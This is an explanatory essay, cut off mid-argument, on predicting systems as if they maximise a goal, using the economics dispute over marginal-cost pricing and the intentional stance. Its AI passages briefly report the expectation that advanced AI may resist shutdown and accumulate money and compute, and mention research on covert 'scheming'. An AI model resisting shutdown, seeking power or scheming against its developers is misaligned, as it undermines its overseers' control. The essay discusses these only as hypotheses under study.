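# When advanced AI can be predicted as if it maximised a goal: evidence from firms and from AI systems

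## What it means to predict a system from its goal

A goal-based prediction is a forecast of what a person, organisation or machine will do, made by assuming that it has a goal and working out which available action would best serve that goal. Much of economics relies on such predictions. To predict how a fuel tax will affect prices, an economist usually assumes that oil companies seek profit and works out what a company that cared only about profit would charge. Economists have argued since the 1940s over whether this method is sound, because few managers seem to make the calculations it attributes to them.

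The same argument has now started about AI. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to resist shutdown and to gather money and computing power, because doing so would help with almost any goal a system might have. Others doubt that AI systems have goals stable enough to support such a forecast. The record for firms is longer, and economists can compare the prices companies charged with those a profit-maximiser would have charged.

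### The four parts of the forecast

To predict a system from its goal, a forecaster has to specify the goal, the system's beliefs, the actions available to it, and the rule it uses to choose an action given the other three. *The Knowledge Level*, by the computer scientist Allen Newell (1980), laid out nearly this scheme for artificial intelligence. In one of Newell's illustrations, a woman knows where a restaurant is and has said she will meet a friend there, but she has not turned up. The friend may have been wrong about her goal, because she no longer wants to come; about her beliefs, because she has the wrong address after all; about her available actions, because her train has stopped in a tunnel; or about her choice rule, because she wanted to come, knew the way and had the means, but forgot. She would be absent in all four cases, so her absence alone does not show which part of the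 prediction was wrong.

Newell's version of the choice rule, the "principle of rationality", is that an agent will select an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. This does not always determine which action the agent will take. If two actions would each lead to a goal, the rule allows either, and if two goals conflict, it may not select any action. Newell illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must signal her lover towards one of two doors, with a tiger behind one and her loveliest rival behind the other. An observer who knew everything the princess knows and wants might still be unable to predict which door she would choose.

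Economists usually adopt a stricter rule. A goal-maximiser, in their sense, gives every possible outcome a score for how well it serves the goal, weights each score by how likely the outcome seems given its beliefs, and takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, it picks the action *a* for which

Σ p(s | a) × u(s)

is largest, where p(s | a) is the probability it attaches to outcome *s* if it does *a*, and u(s) is the score of that outcome. The stricter rule gives sharper forecasts, and it is easier to catch out.

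*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a failure caused by false beliefs alone. A delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the customer's address will set a pizza down in traffic. A forecaster who knew the drone's goal but assumed its map was accurate would predict the wrong landing place. An onlooker who assumed the map was accurate and tried to infer the goal from the landing would do worse, and might conclude that the operator wanted to block the road. Behaviour alone does not reveal a system's goal because, as Levine points out, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs.

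It is seldom hard to infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that people already have a fair idea of what a dog wants, so they can work out from its movements what it believes about an unattended plate of food. With language models, the systems trained on text that underlie most current AI, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, so the observer has to guess both from the same actions.

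Some of this can be tested experimentally. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked sixteen questions, some about probabilities and some about what to do. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

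The same experiment also provides evidence about the choice rule. Smolin and Wilder described one decision in three equivalent ways: act if the probability is above a third; act, bearing in mind that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm; or take a bet at two to one. A maximiser of expected score should start to act at the same probability under all three wordings. The strongest model came close to this. Weaker models' thresholds changed with the wording, and were often higher when the decision was described as a bet, so a forecaster who knew a model's belief could still have predicted the wrong decision. Smolin and Wilder add that a dislike of risk might explain the caution over bets, in which case the forecaster's error would be about the goal rather than the choice rule.

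### The intentional stance

Predicting a system from its goal doesn't require that the system really have one. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) used the term *intentional stance* for treating a thing as a rational agent because doing so predicts what it will do. Someone taking this stance works out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

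Dennett compares this with two other strategies. Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its makers built it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But predicting what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires going back to physics.

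The intentional stance is especially useful when the other two stances are impractical, as in chess. It is often better at ruling actions out than at picking one. A chess player usually has a great many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen are worth considering. Assuming that the opponent wants to win therefore shortens the list of likely moves considerably, even when it doesn't single out one. Likewise, nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases this way, but one may be very confident that the trader will not buy utilities today.

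Predicting a system from its goal even works, up to a point, on things that nobody supposes to have goals. An electrician explained to Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path, so you can protect a buried water pump by giving the lightning a better path. This is an *as-if model*, which predicts a system's behaviour using a process that the system need not actually go through.

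The stance can also give correct predictions without adding any predictive power. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. This sort of fitting is harder to notice with a complicated system. If someone sees a firm pass up a profit and decides that it must have wanted market share, then sees it give up market share and decides that it must have wanted prestige, they have predicted neither choice.

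Rival models can be abused in the same way. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966, first published in 1953), the economist Milton Friedman discussed a colleague's proposal that businesses have an "irresistible tendency" to set prices from their average costs. The colleague then allowed that businesses might charge less than this to meet competition and more when buyers were plentiful. Friedman asked what evidence could contradict a proposal with these exceptions.

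Dennett holds that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable by the intentional stance, so a system that the stance predicts well does have beliefs and goals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance only as a practical strategy, and warns against taking a language model's behaviour as evidence of real intentions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly criticises research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims that an AI system's developers do not share. It argues that papers in that field describe observed behaviour in language that implies beliefs and preferences. A forecaster does not have to settle this dispute, as long as the ascribed goal predicts something that nobody knew beforehand.

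### Valid for which question?

A simplified description is a *valid abstraction* if its predictions are accurate enough for a stated question, over a stated range of conditions, and better than those of the available alternatives. The definition draws heavily on Friedman's argument that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic if its predictions are good enough for the purpose or better than the alternatives. Accepting either condition alone seems too generous, because a model may beat its rivals and still be too inaccurate to act on, and an accurate model is hardly worth using if a rule of thumb predicts as well.

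Even for very simple devices, whether a goal predicts behaviour depends on the conditions. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at a certain temperature, and knowing this is enough for most purposes. Levine imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat then turns on the air conditioner, which cools the room further.

Whether an assumption predicts well depends as much on the question as on the conditions, as Friedman's own example shows. To forecast how a permanent rise in cigarette tax would affect shop prices, he was willing to treat the cigarette companies as perfect competitors, meaning firms that sell identical goods and are each too small to affect the price. He had no data to back this forecast. The same assumption would have failed badly for wartime price controls. Costs must have risen during the Second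 World War while the legal price stayed fixed, so perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes. The companies kept fairly well to the legal price and made substantially more. Friedman's explanation is that each wanted to protect its market share and its brand, particularly since a tax on excess profits passed much of the cost of doing so to the government.

Smolin and Wilder's finding is similarly limited. They conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for highly capable models, but they tested this only on one-off decisions and leave other kinds of task to future work.

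### A tax that tells two firms apart

Suppose a firm is the only seller of a product. To sell Q units, it can charge at most P = 100 − Q, so each additional unit lowers that price by 1. Each unit costs 20 to make.

*Marginal cost* is what one more unit adds to the firm's costs, which here is always 20. *Marginal revenue* is what one more unit adds to its takings. This is less than the price, because the firm has to lower the price of all its other units in order to sell the extra one. Total revenue is P × Q, or 100Q − Q², and the slope of that curve, 100 − 2Q, is the marginal revenue. While marginal revenue is above marginal cost, making another unit raises profit. Once it falls below, making another unit lowers profit. The firm therefore earns most where the two are equal:

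100 − 2Q = 20, which gives Q = 40 and P = 60.

It makes 40 on each of 40 units, a profit of 1,600.

The owner of another firm in an identical market has never heard of marginal revenue and charges three times what a unit costs. A unit costs 20, so this firm charges 60 and, like the first, sells 40 units and earns 1,600. An economist could not tell from the two firms' books which owner used which method to set the price.

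Then the government taxes each unit at 10, which raises unit cost to 30. The maximiser solves 100 − 2Q = 30, sells 35 units at 65 and earns 35 × 35 = 1,225. The firm that sets its price at three times unit cost charges 90, sells 10 units and earns 60 × 10 = 600. A finance ministry that assumed this second firm was a maximiser would expect 350 in tax from it but collect only 100.

Habits other than tripling also fit the figures from before the tax. A firm that always adds 40 to its cost would have charged 60, and so would one that never changes its price.

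| How the firm sets its price | Price before tax | Price after tax | Units sold after tax | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 60 | 65 | 35 | 1,225 |
| Charges three times cost | 60 | 90 | 10 | 600 |
| Adds 40 to cost | 60 | 70 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Never changes its price | 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |

The firm that adds 40 to its cost and the firm that never changes its price each earn only 25 less than the maximum profit, a shortfall of about 2 per cent. Treating both as maximisers would therefore predict their profits very well, but it would get the price rise wrong, because the first firm raises its price by twice as much as a maximiser would and the second doesn't raise it at all.

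More data of the same kind might not help either. Suppose that over twenty years all prices double, so that buyers will pay twice as much for any given quantity and each unit costs 40 to make. The maximiser now charges 120, and so does the firm that sets its price at three times its cost, so the data would fit both models. To tell the models apart, the economist needs a change in cost without a matching change in demand, which the tax provides.

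Economists call this the identification problem. James Heckman (1999) explains in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* that many models can be consistent with the same data, so an analyst has to choose among them using assumptions from outside the data. Even the effect of a tax may not show which model is right. Friedman notes that a price rise exactly equal to a new tax fits both a competitive industry whose costs do not vary with output and a monopolist facing a demand curve of a particular shape.

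Goals are appealing as a basis for prediction because they may stay the same when other things change. A firm that wanted profit before a tax presumably wants it afterwards, so one can work out what the firm will do under a policy that no government has tried. But Heckman judges the record of economic models built on stable preferences and technology to be mixed at best, because economists have found few parameters in the data that stay constant.

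Anyone forecasting the behaviour of advanced AI is in much the same position as the economist before the tax, because they must predict systems that nobody has built yet, or existing systems in conditions that nobody has tried. The records come from training and testing, where a system that pursues a goal can behave identically to one with a habit that happens to score well. Levine notes that a system trained to earn a numerical reward often does not seek that reward in use, especially where conditions differ from those of its training.

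## The dispute over whether managers calculate marginal cost

Before the tax, the firm that tripled its costs and the firm that maximised profit charged the same price, so an economist couldn't tell them apart by price alone. The economist could instead ask the owners how they set their prices. A group of economists at Oxford did this in the 1930s, and the answers started a long dispute over the "marginalist" theory of the firm, in which a firm expands output until marginal revenue equals marginal cost. Mongin (1997), in *The Marginalist Controversy*, dates the dispute from 1939 to about 1955.

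### What the businessmen said

*Roy Harrod and the Oxford Economists' Research Group's Inquiry on Prices* (Besomi, 1998) places the interviews between 1936 and 1939. *Price Theory and Business Behaviour* (Hall and Hitch, 1939) reported on 38 of the businesses: 33 manufacturers, three retailers and two builders. Most described roughly the same method, which Hall and Hitch called the "full cost" rule. The firm starts with the direct cost of a unit, adds a percentage for overheads, then adds a conventional percentage for profit, often 10 per cent. If the direct cost is 10 and overheads add 50 per cent, the full cost is 15, and a 10 per cent profit makes the price 16.50. This calculation leaves out how many customers the firm would lose by charging more.

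Twelve of the firms always kept to the rule, and fifteen did so in normal times. Three textile firms accepted it in principle but found trade too depressed to follow it. Only one of the eight firms that did not follow it seemed to be trying to behave roughly as the textbooks described. Many of the businessmen thought the full-cost price was the right price to charge, and eight had something close to a moral objection to selling below it.

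Hall and Hitch also tried, with very little success, to find out what the businessmen knew about demand and marginal cost. Many, perhaps most, did not try to estimate either, according to extracts reprinted in *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price* (2013). The same page quotes John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1939 that most businessmen thought pricing by marginal cost "would rapidly land in bankruptcy anyone who practised it".

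Hall and Hitch found their small sample through personal introductions, and thought these businessmen were probably more efficient and more reflective than most. The firms did not ignore demand altogether. Of the eighteen that followed the rule normally or in principle, twelve said they would go below full cost if trade became very bad. A firm that charged whatever the market would bear would also go above full cost in a boom, but only two of the thirty adherents said they would.

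Hall and Hitch offered an explanation for why prices changed so little. Suppose a firm has a few close rivals and expects them to match any price cut but ignore any price rise. It will then lose many customers if it charges more and gain few if it charges less, so its demand curve has a kink at the current price. Suppose also that it sells 40 units at a price of 60, and would lose two units for each 1 it added to the price but gain only two-thirds of a unit for each 1 it took off. Marginal revenue is then 40 just below the current output and 0 just above it, so the firm earns most by keeping the price at 60 as long as marginal cost is between 0 and 40. If its own marginal cost rose from 20 to 35 while its rivals' costs stayed the same, a perfect maximiser would do nothing, exactly like a firm that never changes its price. If costs rose across the whole industry, however, all the firms could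 raise their prices together.

This explanation fits poorly with the interviews. As Mongin points out, it assumes that firms maximise profit and have a view of their demand curve, but Hall and Hitch had just reported that firms had no such view.

The American labour economist Richard Lester (1946) reached similar doubts by studying wages. A minimum wage introduced in the southern United States around 1940 had raised labour costs there relative to the North. Other things being equal, a profit-maximiser employs fewer workers when they cost more, but in some of the affected industries, employment had grown faster in the South. In a questionnaire, Lester asked companies how they reacted to such cost increases. Mongin lists their answers in order of frequency: they worked more efficiently, installed labour-saving equipment, put more effort into sales, changed the price or quality of their products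 and, least often, cut output and employment.

Lester was struck that the textbook response came at the bottom of the list. The answer at the top was almost as hard to reconcile with the theory. A firm that can save money by becoming more efficient after a wage rise could presumably have done so before, so it had not been maximising profit. Buying labour-saving equipment is weaker evidence against the theory, because a machine may well become worth buying only once wages rise. The employment figures are also hard to interpret on their own, since demand for southern goods may have grown faster too.

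### Machlup's driver

Fritz Machlup (1946) replied to both Lester and the Oxford economists. He distrusted questionnaires because the firms that reply may be untypical, and because an economist and a manager may mean different things by the same word. He also argued that Lester had at most refuted the simplest marginalist model, short-run profit maximisation under perfect competition. According to Mongin, Machlup thought the firms' answers were compatible with virtually any other marginalist model.

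Machlup's best-known argument compares a manager to a driver deciding whether to overtake a lorry on a two-lane road. A full account of the decision would include the speeds of the car, the lorry and any oncoming traffic, the distances between them, the car's acceleration and the state of the road. Drivers don't measure these things or solve equations. They look at the road, judge by feel whether there is room, and are usually right. Someone who knew the speeds and distances could still predict fairly well when a driver would pull out, and could say with some confidence that the driver would wait for a longer gap on a wet road. Machlup thought that a manager deciding how many workers to hire sizes up the situation in much the same way, and should no more be expected to give a figure for marginal cost than a driver should be expected to give the equations for overtaking.

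The analogy shows that a person can make a good decision without being able to state the calculation behind it, but not that managers are as good at pricing as drivers are at overtaking. A driver who misjudges the gap finds out within seconds, whereas a firm that charges 5 per cent too much may never find out. Machlup claimed only that the theory predicts the direction in which prices, output and employment move after a change. Mongin replies that Lester's evidence, and part of Hall and Hitch's, was about such movements.

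The full-cost rule may also be closer to profit maximisation than it looks. For a firm with some control over its price, the condition that marginal revenue equals marginal cost can be rewritten as

(P − MC) / P = 1 / e

where P is the price, MC is marginal cost, and *e* is the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If *e* is 1.5, the margin should be two-thirds of the price, so the best price is three times marginal cost. The owner who always tripled costs was therefore following the ideal rule for a market where elasticity stays at 1.5. The rule failed after the tax because the demand line P = 100 − Q becomes more elastic as the price rises.

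This helps reconcile a fixed percentage margin with profit maximisation only if the cost that firms mark up is close to marginal cost. Heflebower (1955) collected evidence in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices* that it often was. In most manufacturing studies, the cost of making one more unit was about the same over a wide range of output, so direct cost per unit was a fair approximation of marginal cost.

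Heflebower also doubted that firms followed the full-cost rule as closely as they claimed. General Motors made elaborate full-cost calculations, but its prices were generally below the calculated ones and only occasionally above. Interviews across many industries often supported the rule, while detailed studies of single industries, such as newsprint, farm machinery and petroleum refining, usually did not. Also, if two rivals with different costs have to charge the same price for similar goods, they cannot both be adding a standard margin to their own costs.

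### Friedman's argument

Friedman's essay changed the question from how managers set prices to what evidence could show the theory wrong. For Friedman, the purpose of a theory is to predict things that nobody has yet observed, including past events. If a theory implies that something happened in 1906, for example, economists can test it by searching the records. He argued that they should reject a theory if its predictions fail often, or more often than a rival theory's. If the predictions survive, economists may accept the theory provisionally, with more confidence the more chances it has had to fail.

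The next step is to count only predictions about the kind of thing the theory is supposed to explain. Economists use the theory of the firm to explain prices and quantities, so on this view a manager's account of how the firm chose its price is evidence about something else. Friedman thought testing the theory with such accounts was about as good as testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they had lived so long. But he allowed that interviews could suggest new hypotheses.

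Friedman then argued that a good theory is bound to have unrealistic assumptions, because it is useful for explaining a lot with a little and so must leave out nearly everything about the situation. For example, the law of falling bodies treats a ball dropped from a roof as if it were falling in a vacuum. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and the only way to tell whether that is close enough to zero is to drop things. It is close enough for a ball but not for a feather. Friedman even claimed that more significant theories generally have less realistic assumptions, though he added in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions don't make a theory significant.

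One can predict where a tree's leaves will grow by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, knows the relevant physics, and can move at once to any free position. This correctly implies that leaves will usually be denser on the south side of the tree, and less so if something shades that side, even though leaves know no physics and can't move about. Similarly, one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he works out the best angles from complicated formulas, though he may say that he just figures it out. We trust the prediction because a player who couldn't achieve much the same result would not be an expert.

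Friedman took the same view of firms. He held that, under a wide range of circumstances, they behave as if they knew their cost and demand curves and maximised expected returns. In his view, a businessman's statement that he prices at average cost is no better a test of this hypothesis than a billiard player's statement that he rubs a rabbit's foot is of the hypothesis about his shots. To support the hypothesis about firms, Friedman argued that those falling far short of maximising returns are unlikely to survive, and that economists had applied it to countless problems without finding it contradicted.

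Friedman admitted that this record of success was extremely hard to document because it was scattered across articles and memoranda on particular problems. That is a serious weakness in an essay that makes successful prediction the only test. His opponents also used evidence other than what managers said about themselves. Friedman acknowledged in a footnote that Lester had cited changes in employment after minimum-wage increases, and after a German employment scheme known as the Papen plan, as evidence against the theory. Of the other economists in the exchange, only George Stigler had responded to this evidence.

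Interviews may also be more useful than Friedman allowed. Alan Blinder's *On Sticky Prices* reports interviews with 200 randomly selected firms about their pricing. Blinder reasoned that a pool player who can't explain mechanics should still recognise the explanation in plain English. Similarly, an economist can describe several theories of pricing to a manager and ask which sounds familiar. The manager might still be wrong, but this is a better test than asking for a marginal cost figure.

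### A rival theory of the firm

Friedman demanded that critics produce a theory that predicts better, and Herbert Simon went some way towards supplying one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described a decision-maker who sets a target, considers options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. The target gradually rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Simon called this *satisficing*.

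The firm from the earlier example, which faces the demand line P = 100 − Q and a unit cost of 20, can earn at most 1,600. If its owner is content with 1,500, any price from 50 to 70 will do, and the choice may depend on history or on which price the owner thinks of first. When the tax raises unit cost to 30, the firm can earn at most 1,225. No price meets the target any more, so the owner has to find savings or accept a lower profit. A satisficing firm would therefore respond to higher costs by looking for savings it could have made before, and this is the response Lester's companies most often reported.

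But the theory is less precise, because a range from 50 to 70 is a poor forecast of a price. Friedman could fairly ask Simon where the target comes from and how quickly it moves. If the target rises whenever it is easy to meet, it may end up so close to the maximum that the two theories make nearly the same prediction.

Simon also attacked the logic of Friedman's essay, in remarks published in 1963. Friedman assumes economists can observe that prices are at the profit-maximising level, but dismisses direct evidence on whether managers want to maximise profit and are able to. Simon thought this was backwards. Economists can see a price, but they can't tell whether it maximises profit without knowing the firm's costs and demand, whereas they can study fairly directly what managers try to do and can calculate. Friedman's best answer is that he can predict that a tax will raise the price, and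 check whether it does, without observing the maximum. This works well for the direction of a change but less well for its size. In the earlier example, the profit-maximising firm and two of its rivals all raised their prices after the tax, but by 5, 10 and 30 respectively.

Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) gave a fuller account of how firms decide. It describes a firm as a coalition of people who want different things. The sales department wants low prices and full warehouses, and the finance department wants neither. The firm rarely settles such conflicts, but deals with one goal at a time and relies on standing rules. It looks for new solutions mainly when it misses a target, starting with the part of the business where the problem appeared and with options similar to what it did last time. In good years it builds up slack, such as generous budgets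 and surplus staff, which it can cut in bad years.

They tested part of this on one department of a large department store. They found that the buyer priced ordinary stock by dividing an item's cost by 0.6 and moving the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $3 sold for $4.95. Rules of this kind predicted, to the exact cent, about 95 per cent of a sample of ordinary prices and nearly 90 per cent of markdowns. Friedman had asked for this kind of evidence, the prediction of actual prices, and it was far more precise than anything he offered for profit maximisation.

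But Friedman had asked for better predictions over an equally wide range of phenomena, and Cyert and March had learned their rules by studying the same department whose behaviour they then predicted. The rules could not be used to explain why the margin was 40 per cent rather than 20, or to predict when the store would change it. That hardly matters for predicting what the store will charge next week, but predicting prices after a change in the law requires knowing whether the store will keep the rule. The assumption that the store maximises profit at least offers an answer.

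### Different ways to be unrealistic

An assumption can be "unrealistic" in several different ways, and Friedman's critics have shown that he did not always distinguish them. The philosopher Alan Musgrave, in *"Unreal Assumptions" in Economic Theory* (1981), separated three kinds of assumption. A *negligibility assumption* is that a factor is present but will make no detectable difference, like air resistance on a falling ball. A *domain assumption* restricts the theory to cases where the factor is absent. A *heuristic assumption* simplifies the first round of calculation, and the theorist intends to drop it later. For example, Newton first treated a planet as if it were the only one circling the sun, although he knew that planets attract one another, and then added corrections.

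The assumption that managers know their marginal cost could be any of these. If it is a negligibility assumption, managers' ignorance should have no noticeable effect on prices, and economists can check whether it does. If it is a domain assumption, Hall and Hitch's interviews suggest that the theory applies to very few firms. If it is a heuristic assumption, economists still have to build a theory for managers who don't know their costs. Musgrave warned that economists can retreat from one kind of assumption to another. When a prediction fails, they can switch from claiming that a factor doesn't matter to claiming that the theory was only ever about cases without it, and not acknowledge the change.

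Friedman could reply that his essay already treats the range over which a theory works as part of the theory, and that nobody can work out this range from how realistic the assumptions are. At 30,000 feet the air is much thinner than at sea level, so a vacuum is a more realistic assumption there. Yet the vacuum formula is noticeably less accurate for a ball falling from 30,000 to 20,000 feet than for one dropped from a roof, because the longer fall gives the ball time to reach a speed at which air resistance matters. This is a good answer to anyone who judges a theory by its assumptions alone. But economists still need to find out where the theory of the firm stops working, and Friedman himself complained that they had neglected this.

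The phrase "as if" is ambiguous too. Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of 'as-if' claims*, distinguishes the claim that A behaves as if it were B from the underlying idea that A is B. The claim can be true when the underlying idea is false, since all that matters is whether A behaves as B would. He then sorts "as if" claims into three kinds:

- An economist may use one to mark something as negligible. Sometimes the description of behaviour is itself wrong, but the error doesn't affect the result: people don't really optimise, for example, but a market might work out much as it would if they did. In other cases the description is accurate enough although it leaves out minor causes, as when people behave as if only self-interest moved them.
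- An economist may describe behaviour accurately by crediting someone with thoughts they don't have. Voters may act as if they had worked out probabilities from opinion polls.
- An economist may simply decline to say what goes on in anyone's head. In some versions of economic theory, "Eve maximises expected utility" only summarises a consistent pattern in what Eve chooses.

These readings need different evidence. If the claim is that each firm's prices are close to the most profitable ones, a single firm's prices could count against it. If the claim is only that market outcomes look as they would if firms had calculated marginal cost, one firm's odd prices are weak evidence against it, because other firms' errors might cancel them out. Friedman wrote that *individual* firms behave as if they maximised returns, so prices at individual firms are a fair test of his claim.

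The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds several incompatible positions in Friedman's essay. In places Friedman treats the realism of an assumption as irrelevant, while elsewhere he treats a lack of realism as a virtue. Mäki argues that if less realistic assumptions were better, physicists should assume infinite air pressure and economists should assume that businessmen try to maximise their losses. He also objects that Friedman confuses leaving things out with getting them wrong. A theory of the wheat market can leave out the colour of the traders' eyes without being false, but a theory in which managers make certain calculations is false if they don't make them.

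Even so, Mäki thinks the essay makes good sense if read as realist, meaning that it treats theories as attempts to describe what actually drives events. Friedman asked why it is worse to ignore a businessman's costs than the colour of his eyes, and answered that costs make more difference to what the businessman does. On Mäki's reading, a successful prediction is indirect evidence that the theory includes the important causes. Mäki doesn't claim that Friedman intended this. A defender of the more usual reading could answer that Mäki's adds little, since we can still only find out whether a cause is important by checking whether including it improves the predictions.

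### Looking under the bonnet

In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1992) compared Friedman's argument to bad advice about buying a used car. The advice is that a good used car is one that drives safely, comfortably and cheaply, so the buyer should test-drive it and not bother opening the bonnet. But a test drive covers only a few miles on a few roads, and the buyer wants to know how the car will run next winter. Looking under the bonnet can reveal a problem, such as a cracked hose, that didn't show up on the drive.

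Hausman accepts that economists want good predictions from a theory. He argues that if they knew how it would perform in every case, its assumptions would be irrelevant. But they know only how it performed in a few past cases and want to use it in new ones, so evidence about how firms make decisions can help them judge whether its past success will continue. The same evidence can help them repair the theory when it fails.

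Friedman preferred to explain the positions of leaves on a tree by growth, because leaves grow more thickly where there is more sun, rather than by supposing that leaves seek the sun. He insisted that the growth theory was better because it covered more phenomena and had survived more tests, not because its assumptions were more realistic. But suppose a new building shades the south side of a tree. If leaves sought the sun and could move instantly, they would rearrange themselves that afternoon, whereas the growth theory predicts that the old arrangement will last for a while. The two theories make the same predictions about undisturbed trees, and someone who knows the mechanism can tell when their predictions will differ.

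Friedman could accept some of this. He wrote that a theory's assumptions can provide indirect evidence for it if they have testable consequences of their own, and that the weight of this evidence depends on how closely those consequences are related to what the theory is meant to predict. He might also have replied that it is often unclear which part of a mechanism matters. Finding that managers use a full-cost rule doesn't show whether they will keep the same margin when demand falls, and Hall and Hitch's own interviews suggest that many would not. Hausman's argument holds despite both replies, because knowing about the rule at least suggests checking whether the margin changes before relying on the theory.

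### Can any price be explained?

The charge that nothing could show profit maximisation to be false is more damaging than the charge that it is false. Whenever a firm appears to pass up a profit, an economist can suppose that taking it would have involved some cost that outsiders can't see. Whatever the firm does, its choice maximises profit after all costs if the economist assumes a large enough hidden cost for every alternative.

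Sometimes the hidden cost is real, and assuming it leads to new predictions. The firm that kept its price at 60 after a tax of 10 gave up 25 in profit, perhaps because changing the price would have cost it 30 in new catalogues and annoyed customers. For any tax *t* small enough for the firm to go on selling, moving to the best price raises profit by *t*²/4, which is 25 for a tax of 10 and 100 for a tax of 20. A firm with a price-changing cost of 30 should therefore ignore the smaller tax and raise its price to 70 after the larger one. If it still charges 60 after the larger tax, the explanation has failed. An economist who then raises the assumed cost to more than 100 is fitting it to the result, not making a prediction.

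In *Cost and Choice*, the economist James Buchanan illustrates this retreat with an old example of hunters who trade their catch. If a beaver takes twice as long to catch as a deer, a theory based on labour time predicts that one beaver will trade for two deer. If the hunters trade at some other rate, an economist can say that they have reasons other than material gain for preferring one kind of hunting, so their true costs differ from the hours they spend. Price then equals marginal cost again, but Buchanan observes that the economist has replaced a predictive theory with a purely logical one.

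Machlup warned in 1946 that if the profit a businessman maximises includes every satisfaction he gets from his work, the theory becomes a set of definitions and loses much of its value as an explanation. Friedman still thought that Machlup had come "perilously close" to making the theory a tautology, a statement true by definition. Friedman considered tautologies useful as a filing system for facts, but insisted that economics needs more than that to predict anything. He therefore answered the charge that the theory is empty by requiring predictions precise enough for observation to contradict them, which is a good defence where economists state those predictions in advance.

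Economists can also protect the theory by changing its other assumptions. Mongin recounts that by 1955 Machlup treated profit maximisation as fixed but let economists adjust the other assumptions to suit the problem, including how much competition the firm faced and how far ahead it looked. He held that they did not need to investigate how much competition there was. With that much freedom, an economist who has already seen a price can usually find a version of profit maximisation that fits it.

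By the mid-1950s, most economists regarded the dispute as settled in favour of marginalism. In America, a report that Heflebower presented at a conference in 1953 contributed to this view. He found that profit margins rose and fell roughly with the business cycle. Mongin thinks this was good empirical work for its time, but objects to Heflebower's conclusion. The formula linking margins to elasticity predicts how large a margin should be, and Heflebower could have tested this prediction at least roughly. Instead, he observed that demand had some effect on prices, as the standard theory predicted, and counted this as a success for the theory.

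## Whether selection produces maximisers, in markets and in training

Friedman argued that firms rarely survive if their profits fall far short of the maximum. If he is right, that would explain how managers who don't know their marginal cost could still charge roughly the right price. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his conclusion that, given natural selection, economists can accept profit maximisation largely because they judge that it sums up the conditions for survival. Similarly, developers train AI systems by reinforcing behaviour that scores well, so one might expect the trained systems to act as if they were maximising the score.

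### Survival without calculation

Three years before Friedman's essay, the economist Armen Alchian made a more careful version of the argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He began by arguing that managers cannot use "maximise profit" as a guide to action when the future is uncertain, because every action has a range of possible results. If one project has a higher average profit and another has less risk of a heavy loss, neither is "the maximum".

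Alchian thought economists could predict markets anyway. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict that everyone still moving after a while will be on it. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic will change, even though no traveller has changed route.

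This reasoning also gave him an answer to Lester. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says on a questionnaire that he won't adjust his workforce. Firms that already use little labour for each machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive. The average surviving firm then uses less labour, as the textbooks predict, even though no manager has responded to the wage. The theory could therefore be right about the population of firms even if it were wrong about every individual firm.

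Alchian claimed less for selection than Friedman did. He argued that a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the maximum, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Some firms also survive by luck. In an example he borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's survival for a hundred years is therefore poor evidence of good management unless one knows how many companies started.

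Firms also copy whatever seems to have worked for others, which was Alchian's explanation for conventional mark-ups like those Hall and Hitch heard about. But he doubted that copying and experiment would lead firms to the best possible policy. He compared a firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but might have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. When the market keeps changing, a firm can't even tell whether its last move was an improvement.

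Stephen Enke (1951) argued that where firms compete actively, only those at or very near the optimum will survive in the long run, so economists can predict the industry as if every firm knew how to maximise.

### How fast, and from what choices

Suppose two firms start with equal capital and reinvest all their profits. One has a rule for running its business that returns 8 per cent a year, and the other has a rule that returns 10 per cent. After *n* years, the better firm's share of their joint capital is

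1.10ⁿ / (1.10ⁿ + 1.08ⁿ).

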